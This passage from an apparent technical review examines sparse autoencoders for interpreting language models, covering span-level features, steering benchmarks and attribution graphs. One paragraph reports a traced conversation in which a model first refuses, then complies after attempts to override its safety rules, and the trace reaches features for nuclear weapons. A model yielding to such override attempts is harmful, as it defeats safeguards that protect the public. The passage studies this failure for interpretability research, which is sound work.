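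The researchers then examined how the codes grouped papers without training on labels. They compressed each code to 50 numbers and looked at each paper's neighbours. The silhouette score is higher when papers are closer to their own field than to the nearest other field. Neighbour purity is the share of a paper's neighbours that belong to its field. For the last column, they assigned each later paper the most common field among its ten nearest earlier papers.

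| Dictionary | Silhouette | Neighbour purity | Later papers classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.086 | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| Temporal | 0.102 | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Mean-Chunk | 0.068 | 66.6% | 73.6% |
| Cross-Chunk | 0.100 | 70.6% | 77.4% |

Mean-Chunk has the lowest score in every column, although it had twice as many high-level features as BatchTopK in the census. So averaging alone did not make the codes better at sorting papers. Cross-Chunk's improvement came from training the SAE to predict the neighbouring passage. In neighbour purity, Cross-Chunk beat the best of the other three by 9.7 percentage points in quantitative biology and 3.9 in quantitative finance, but the token-level SAEs did better in economics and mathematics. The temporal SAE has the highest silhouette score by a small margin.

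These classifiers used only SAE codes, so the results don't show whether any of the dictionaries improve on a plain word count. Economics, physics and biology papers differ so much in vocabulary that counting words would probably work quite well. The split by date is also not fully strict. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs' training text included papers from the same archive, and the language model, released in 2026, may have been trained on some of the later papers.

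Most of the intervals in the study come from resampling the test items or the features. The experiments with few labels also varied which labelled papers the classifier received, but always used the same trained SAEs. Neither procedure measures how much the results would change if the SAEs were retrained. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) gives a rough idea for token-level SAEs. Over five training runs, probe scores averaged across 113 tasks had standard deviations of 0.002 to 0.005. Variation of that size couldn't explain a 13-point difference in retrieval, but it could easily reverse the order of two silhouette scores of 0.100 and 0.102. Results on a single task are likely to vary more than the average.

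A different model or layer could also change the results, since Wang and colleagues used only one of each, as did Der and colleagues in their four description tests.

### Classifiers on raw activations

The most thorough comparison with classifiers that use no dictionary concerns token-level SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They mainly used Gemma 2 9B and its public SAEs. The classifiers without a dictionary used the activation at the last token of each text, while the SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features from that activation's sparse code that differed most between the two classes.

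A researcher who tries many SAEs and reports the one with the best test score will overestimate how useful SAEs are. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each task on validation data and only then looked at its test score. They did this once with five kinds of ordinary classifier and once with SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them also didn't improve the average score when there were few training examples or one class was rare. When some labels were wrong, an SAE probe did no better than logistic regression on the raw activations, and it often did worse on texts that differed from the training examples, such as translations.

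These tests read only the last token, which may not represent a longer text well. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic had reported a small advantage for SAE codes pooled by maximum over all tokens. They had treated the raw activations the same way, taking the maximum of each number in the vector. That makes a weak baseline, because a single number in an activation usually has no meaning of its own. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore trained a classifier that learns how to pool the activations. Its score for a text with activations $x_t$ is

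$$\sum_t w_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(x_t \cdot q)}{\sum_s \exp(x_s \cdot q)}$$

The vector $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, and $v$ determines what the classifier extracts from each token's activation. If $q$ is zero, all tokens have equal weight and the classifier uses the mean activation, which is also the input to a turn-averaged SAE. With a different $q$, the classifier can put most of the weight on a single informative token, as maximum pooling does.

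SAE probes on the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. Maximum pooling raised this share to 19.6% when the baselines still used only the last token, but the share fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also pool. Most of the apparent benefit of pooled codes therefore came from using more of the text. This experiment used only about half of the tasks, so the drop from 19.6% to 8.7% represents a handful of tasks.

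The same doubt applies to Gallifant and colleagues' results with summed codes, because their baseline on raw activations also used only the last token. Their method also reduces each feature to on or off, a step that Kantamneni and colleagues tested and found had no significant benefit. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, warns against attributing the disagreement to pooling alone, because the two studies also differ in their features, classifiers and baselines. It recommends varying one choice at a time while keeping the model, layer, data and tuning effort the same.

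The best pooling rule also depends on the task. In *AbsTopK* (2025), mean pooling worked slightly better than max pooling across 35 classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or topic. These properties usually hold throughout a text. Max pooling did best when Claude instead had to recognise a turn by its details.

Kantamneni and colleagues did not test span-level codes, so none of this shows that such codes are poor inputs for a classifier. But a turn-averaged or chunk-level code can only make information already in the mean activation easier to use. Comparing a classifier trained on the code with one trained directly on the mean would show whether it does.

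Individual features can still be more informative than individual neurons. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured how differently each unit responds to different classes of text, on a scale from 0 to 1. On news articles from four categories, the average was 0.37 for the dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's activations and 0.65 to 0.71 for SAE features. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because any unit that is active for only one class gets a 1. Sparse features can easily do this because they are rarely active, while the numbers in a raw activation are almost never zero. The result is also consistent with SAE probes failing to beat ordinary ones, because a classifier on raw activations can combine all the dimensions and doesn't need any single one to be informative.

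A readable feature can also expose a problem in the data. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated the two quite well but responded mainly to full stops. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about writing style. The researchers found the same problem with ordinary logistic regression by running it on other text and seeing that it responded most strongly to punctuation.

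In a dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, one SAE feature often conflicted with the labels, and a majority vote of three language models suggested that about a quarter of the labels were wrong. Logistic regression trained on the faulty labels could also find mislabelled sentences, but the single feature was considerably more accurate on them. The SAE had learned the feature without labels, so the labelling errors could not distort it.

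## Does the language model itself use span-level units?

A feature can describe a text well even if the language model doesn't use it to process that text. Two kinds of experiment can test whether the model uses it. Some look for positions where the model collects a span's content, since later tokens could then read it. Others change a feature while the model runs and check whether the output changes as the feature's description predicts. The two kinds can give different answers. A model might store a good summary of a paragraph at its last token, in which case averaging over the paragraph would dilute it. Or shifting the activations at every token of a paragraph in the same direction might reliably change the output, even though the model stores no summary anywhere.

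### Where the content of a span collects

Because a language model processes text from left to right, the last token of a span is the natural place to look for a summary. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, compare "The bar closes at 4" with "The bar is made of metal". The activation at "bar" is the same in both sentences, so only later positions can encode the difference in meaning.

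Der and colleagues cite two 2023 studies as evidence for such gathering, one by Geva and colleagues on the last token of names and one by Gurnee and Tegmark on full stops. Both studies used models that are now several generations old. More recent results with dictionaries are consistent with theirs. For example, Luo and colleagues found slow features most often at punctuation and conjunctions, and Shan and colleagues found that using the last token worked better than pooling in their work on code.

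Finding information at a full stop doesn't prove that the model retrieves it from there when processing later tokens. To show that, researchers would have to erase or replace the activation at the full stop and check that the output changes more than after the same edit elsewhere in the sentence.

If content collects at a few positions, averaging dilutes it, just as it dilutes a single "not". In a 170-token turn, a feature with strength 10 at one full stop and 0 elsewhere averages about 0.06. Attention avoids this dilution because a later token can attend almost entirely to that full stop.

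Some properties, though, are spread over many tokens instead of collecting at single positions. As evidence, Der and colleagues cite 2025 work on "persona vectors", which represent character traits such as flattery. Researchers find these vectors by subtracting the model's average activations over one set of replies from its average over another. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), the usefulness of such averages motivated the turn-averaged SAE. If a property is present at nearly every token, averaging loses little of it, and the model doesn't have to store it at a particular position.

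The model could also compute an average itself. An attention head adds a weighted sum of transformed activations to a later position. If it weights every token in a span equally, its output is a linear function of the span's average activation, apart from a normalisation step. Neither Der and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report looking for heads that do this over a turn or a passage, so this is only a possibility.

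### Steering with chunk-level features

Wang and colleagues tested 1,000 features from each of their dictionaries by pushing the model along each feature's direction. With $d_f$ for the direction and $\gamma$ for the strength, the intervention changes the activation at every token to

$$x_t' = x_t + \gamma\,\frac{d_f}{\|d_f\|_2}$$

The push is the same at every token, both in the prompt and in the text the model writes, so the average over any chunk moves by exactly that amount. This makes it a natural way to test features that an SAE has learned from averages.

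The model continued a 192-token prompt by up to 32 tokens, once with the push and once without. A judge model then compared the two continuations without knowing which SAE the feature came from. It rated the movement toward the described concept, $C$, from 0 to 100, where 50 means no change. It also rated how much of the original coherence remained, $H$, where 100 means no loss. The score is

$$s = C\left(0.7 + 0.3\,\frac{H}{100}\right)$$

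so an unchanged continuation gets 50. Mean-Chunk, the SAE that reconstructs a passage's own average, had the highest mean score, ahead of both token-level dictionaries. This is evidence that directions learned from averages can influence what the model writes.

The scoring is lenient about coherence. A continuation that is entirely about the concept but unusable as text still scores 70, close to the 75 given to a perfectly coherent continuation that clearly moves toward the concept. An SAE whose features make the model repeat relevant words could therefore score quite well.

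A larger concern is how Wang and colleagues chose the steering strength. They tried 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 for every feature, and if none of these changed the text, they tried 15, 20, 30 and 50 until one did. They kept only the best score for each feature. They reasonably present the result as a measure of attainable steering, but the best of several noisy scores is too high on average. If a feature has no real effect on the concept, and its scores at five strengths vary independently around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the best of the five will average about 62. With a standard deviation of 5, it will average about 56.

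All the dictionaries went through the same procedure, but those whose features change the text more erratically gain more from keeping the best score. In practice, neighbouring strengths probably give similar scores, which would make the effect smaller than in this example. The procedure also hides failures, because a feature still gets a neutral 50 if a weak push leaves the text unchanged and stronger ones move it away from the concept. Choosing each feature's strength on some prompts and scoring it on others would fix both problems, but Wang and colleagues describe no such split.

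The passage-level descriptions can put token-level features at a disadvantage here too, because pushing the model toward a single word may look like a failure. But a feature for something like the structure of an argument has little room to show its effect in 32 tokens.

### AxBench and its simple baselines

Wang and colleagues compared SAEs only with each other. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) had already compared token-level SAEs with methods that need no dictionary, and the SAEs did poorly. The benchmark uses two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models and 500 concepts for each of four layers, taken from published descriptions of SAE features. It tests whether each method can make the model include a given concept in its answers to general instructions.

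A judge rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three points: whether it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. Incoherent text about the right concept therefore scores zero here, though it can score 70 out of 100 under Wang and colleagues' formula. For each concept, Wu and colleagues used five instructions to choose the strength and another five to score the result.

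They also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. The detection score in the table is the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
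| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

A method that detects a concept well may steer poorly. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAEs. Choosing an SAE feature with labelled examples improved detection from 0.695 to 0.917, but did not improve steering. So even an accurate description of when a feature is active doesn't show what the feature does. Goel, Kauvar and Turner argue in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* for looking instead at a feature's connections to later parts of the model.

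Difference of means, which finds a direction the way researchers find persona vectors, scored better than the SAE feature in about 59% of comparisons, counting ties as half. A direction computed from averages can therefore steer better than one from a token-level dictionary, although its score of 0.239 out of 2 is weak.

AxBench did not include a span-level dictionary. It attributes the SAEs' poor results partly to the feature descriptions, which tend to name token-level patterns and miss more abstract ones. Features described at the level of whole passages might do better, but they would need to compete with prompting and the difference of means on the same concepts.

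### Later replies to AxBench

Some of the poor results may come from how researchers steer the model. Xie (2025) found in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model* that a constant push along a feature often made the model repeat single words. Xie therefore used only the most relevant feature and let the push fade from token to token. With these changes, SAE steering beat the difference of means on mathematical reasoning and matched it on a test of following instructions. Wang and colleagues' experiment, which used a constant push at every token, may therefore underestimate what some features can do.

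Jørgensen and Hansen changed the choice of features. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature $i$ of a token-level SAE, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active:

$$F_i = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \mathbf{1}\big[f_i(x_t) > 0\big]$$

The bracket is 1 for a token where the feature is active and 0 otherwise. If posts with a high share tended to have the tag "baseball", the feature got that label. Taking this share is another way to pool token codes into a code for a whole text.

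The matching score penalises false alarms heavily. For a tag on 1% of posts, one false alarm counts about as much as ten missed posts. Jørgensen and Hansen also dropped features that seemed unlikely to affect the output and tags with fewer than 50 posts, then kept the 50 best remaining matches. They fixed each chosen feature at a high value while Gemma 2 9B answered 20 instructions. They chose the value by cross-validation, scoring it only on instructions that had not been used to choose it.

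On several of the sites, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting was better overall, but not by much when Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at whether the concept appeared in the answer. These features evidently make the model write about the topic in their label. Part of the improvement comes from easier concepts, because prompting also scored higher than it had in AxBench. The comparison with LoRA is indirect because LoRA was scored on AxBench's concepts.

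The study shows what a small, carefully selected set of features can do, but provides little evidence about typical features. Still, the selected features steered better than random ones with their old published descriptions, even without the filter for likely effects on the output. This may be because a feature that is active on much of a post represents the post's subject, while one that is active on a few scattered words represents those words. If so, some token-level dictionaries already contain features that work at the scale of a passage, and pooling helps to find them.

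Jørgensen and Hansen nevertheless call steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for checking what a feature means than for running a product.

### Attribution graphs with one node per turn

Steering tests features one at a time, while an attribution graph estimates many effects at once for a single conversation. Its nodes are active features at several layers, along with the model's possible next tokens. Each edge is an estimate of how much one node contributes to another.

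In an ordinary graph, a feature gets a separate node at every token where it is active. Der and colleagues give the example of a ten-turn conversation with 250 tokens, four layers and 128 active features per input. The graph has 128,000 nodes with one set of features per token, but only about 5,000 with one set per turn. An analyst can also get this reduction without a turn-averaged SAE by combining a token-level feature's activity over a turn into one node, as Der and colleagues did in their comparisons.

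Let $A$ be a feature in an earlier turn and $B$ a feature in a later layer, in the same turn or a later one. The weight of the edge between them is

$$W_{A \to B} = \frac{1}{|T_A|}\sum_{t \in T_A} \alpha_{A,t}\,(d_A \cdot g_t)$$

$T_A$ is the turn that contains $A$, $\alpha_{A,t}$ is the feature's strength at token $t$, and $d_A$ is its direction, scaled to length 1. The gradient $g_t$ measures how much $B$'s average response over its own turn would change if the activation at token $t$ changed slightly. Each product estimates what $A$ contributes at one token, and the edge averages these estimates over the turn. For a turn-averaged feature, $\alpha_{A,t}$ is the same at every token, so the edge is the feature's strength times the average of $d_A \cdot g_t$.

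A turn-averaged feature cannot distinguish activity that $B$ depends on from activity that has no effect on $B$. Suppose a turn has four tokens and $B$ depends only on the full stop at the end, so that $d_A \cdot g_t$ is 1 there and 0 at the other three tokens. A token-level feature with strength 2 at the full stop gets an edge of 0.5. If it has strength 2 at the first token instead, its edge is 0, which is correct because activity there does not affect $B$. The average activation is the same in both cases, so a turn-averaged feature with strength 0.5 gets an edge of $0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.125$ in both.

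Der and colleagues also traced a real 14-turn conversation in which the model first refuses, then complies and finally produces repetitive nonsense. Automatic pruning reduced the graph from 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges. The researchers then followed strong edges back from the nonsense by hand. They reached a feature for repetitive output, then one for attempts to override safety rules, and then features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers. With the token-level SAE, they found features for chemical names and the data format JSON, but none for attempts to override safety rules.

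The first account is not necessarily correct just because it is easier to believe, since a person choosing a path through 110,000 edges will tend to prefer one that makes sense. Suppressing the feature for attempts to override safety rules and checking whether the nonsense stops would test this directly, but Der and colleagues don't report such a test for this conversation.

### How well the edges predict interventions

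They did test edges more systematically on 300 other conversations with two, four or six turns. For each conversation, they built a graph with each of three SAEs: the turn-averaged one, the token-level one, and the nested one that learns to reconstruct both tokens and averages. They tested the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph, 36,000 interventions in total. For each edge, they added a vector of length 1 in the direction of $A$ at every token of its turn and measured the change in $B$.

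The edges almost always had the right sign, with agreement averaging about 100% and reaching at least 95% in every graph. The sizes of the effects were harder to predict. The token-level SAE ranked the effects best, and the nested SAE's edge weights were closest to proportional to them. The turn-averaged SAE was weaker on both measures, though its correlations were still significant. All three got worse as conversations got longer, probably because a linear estimate leaves out more of what happens over a long text.

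Der and colleagues attribute the turn-averaged SAE's weaker results to the detail that averaging removes. The way they compared weights with effects may also play a part. To a first approximation, adding the vector at every token changes $B$ by the sum of $d_A \cdot g_t$ over the turn. For a turn-averaged feature of strength $\alpha_A$, this equals

$$\Delta B \approx \frac{|T_A|}{\alpha_A}\,W_{A \to B}$$

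Two edges with the same weight can therefore have different effects. If the features have equal strengths, a push over a 100-token turn has ten times the effect of a push over a 10-token turn. Even if the linear estimates were perfect, the correlation would be imperfect because turns differ in length and features differ in strength. Token-level edges have a similar mismatch. Multiplying each turn-averaged weight by $|T_A|/\alpha_A$ before comparing it with the measured effect would measure the accuracy of the turn-averaged edges more fairly.

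These interventions also don't measure effects on the model's behaviour. They show that intervening on one feature changes another feature's response, but the second feature might have little influence on the reply.

Two further scores measure how much of the model's computation the features cover. Every SAE leaves a reconstruction error, which enters the graph as an error node. Completeness is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from features or the original tokens instead of error nodes, with more weight on nodes that matter more for the output. Replacement is the share of paths from the input to the output that run only through features. The nested SAE scored highest on both at every conversation length, followed by the token-level SAE and then the turn-averaged SAE.

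The turn-averaged SAE probably comes last because it has no features for the differences between tokens within a turn, which later layers also use. The nested SAE's lead is more surprising, because it reconstructs single tokens slightly worse than the token-level SAE. In these graphs it encodes each token separately, and most of its strongest features come from the part trained on averages. So training on averages may help an SAE learn useful features even when averages are not the best place to read those features from.

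### Tracing a reply to a paragraph of the system prompt

Der and colleagues also tested whether the graphs can identify the instruction behind a reply. With Claude's help, they wrote a system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation) with twelve paragraphs on different matters. They then asked eight questions, each aimed at one paragraph. For each question, they calculated the target paragraph's share of the system prompt's total contribution to the output, and compared it with the same paragraph's share when the user made a neutral request. The baseline shares below come from the turn-averaged SAE, and the last two columns give changes in percentage points.

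| Question | Instruction in the target paragraph | Baseline share | Change, turn-averaged | Change, token-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's name and maker | Its identity | 20.2% | +1.8 | +1.9 |
| Feeling hopeless | Give a crisis line | 6.2% | +1.0 | +0.9 |
| A multiplication | Show each step | 6.2% | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| An election | Avoid politics | 8.5% | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| The Olympics in August 2025 | State the knowledge cutoff | 5.1% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
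| A pasta recipe | Decline to discuss cooking | 9.1% | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| A sonnet | Offer a haiku | 4.4% | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Fish near coral reefs | Give detailed marine biology | 13.8% | +0.3 | +0.4 |

The target paragraph's share rose in every case, including with the nested SAE. If rises and falls were equally likely, eight rises out of eight would happen by chance about once in 256 tries, so the direction of the effect is fairly convincing. But the changes are small, from 0.3 to 1.9 points over all three SAEs. With the multiplication, the paragraph on mathematics reaches about 7.0%, still below the 8.3% it would have if all twelve paragraphs contributed equally. Someone looking at a single graph could not pick out the relevant instruction by its share without the neutral request for comparison.

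Even then, another paragraph might have gained more than the target, since Der and colleagues report only the target's change. The rise could also reflect the overlap in subject between a question about multiplication and a paragraph about mathematics, whether or not the model followed the instruction. Deleting the paragraph and checking whether the reply changes would separate these explanations.

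The turn-averaged SAE did about as well as the token-level SAE on this task, so its main advantage in attribution is that its features are easier to read, as in the 14-turn conversation.

### An average as the analyst's own summary

One could object that all of this work studies something that isn't in the model, since the average over a turn exists only because a researcher calculated it. The features would then belong to the researcher's summary, much as a sentence embedding's features belong to the embedding model.

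The reply is that a quantity can be useful for prediction and control even if the model never computes it. Let $\delta_t$ be a small change to the activation at token $t$, and let $y$ be something later in the model, such as the response of another feature or the score of a possible next word. With $g_t$ now standing for the gradient of $y$, the change in $y$ is approximately

$$\Delta y \approx \sum_{t \in T} g_t \cdot \delta_t$$

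If the change is the same vector $\delta$ at every token, this becomes

$$\Delta y \approx \Big(\sum_{t \in T} g_t\Big) \cdot \delta$$

A researcher can thus estimate the effect of a uniform shift in advance, wherever in the span the model stores its information. The shift also moves the average by exactly $\delta$. The high agreement on signs in Der and colleagues' interventions supports such estimates for small shifts, and the steering experiments suggest that larger shifts can also have the intended effect.

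This reply covers only uniform shifts. Many other changes move the average by the same amount but have different effects. If the later text depends only on the full stop's activation, changing the first word's activation moves the average without affecting the output. Moving a feature from the full stop to the first word removes the feature's effect without changing the average. So a direction learned from averages can steer the model successfully even if the model doesn't use the average itself.

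A stricter experiment would redistribute a feature's strength among the tokens of a span while keeping the average fixed. If the model's output stayed the same, a span-level code that kept only the average would lose nothing that matters for the output. If the output changed, it would depend on how strong the feature is at each token, which a token-level code records and the average omits. The result could well differ between features. Redistributing a persona feature that applies to a whole reply might leave the output unchanged, while redistributing a feature for a negation or a name might change it.
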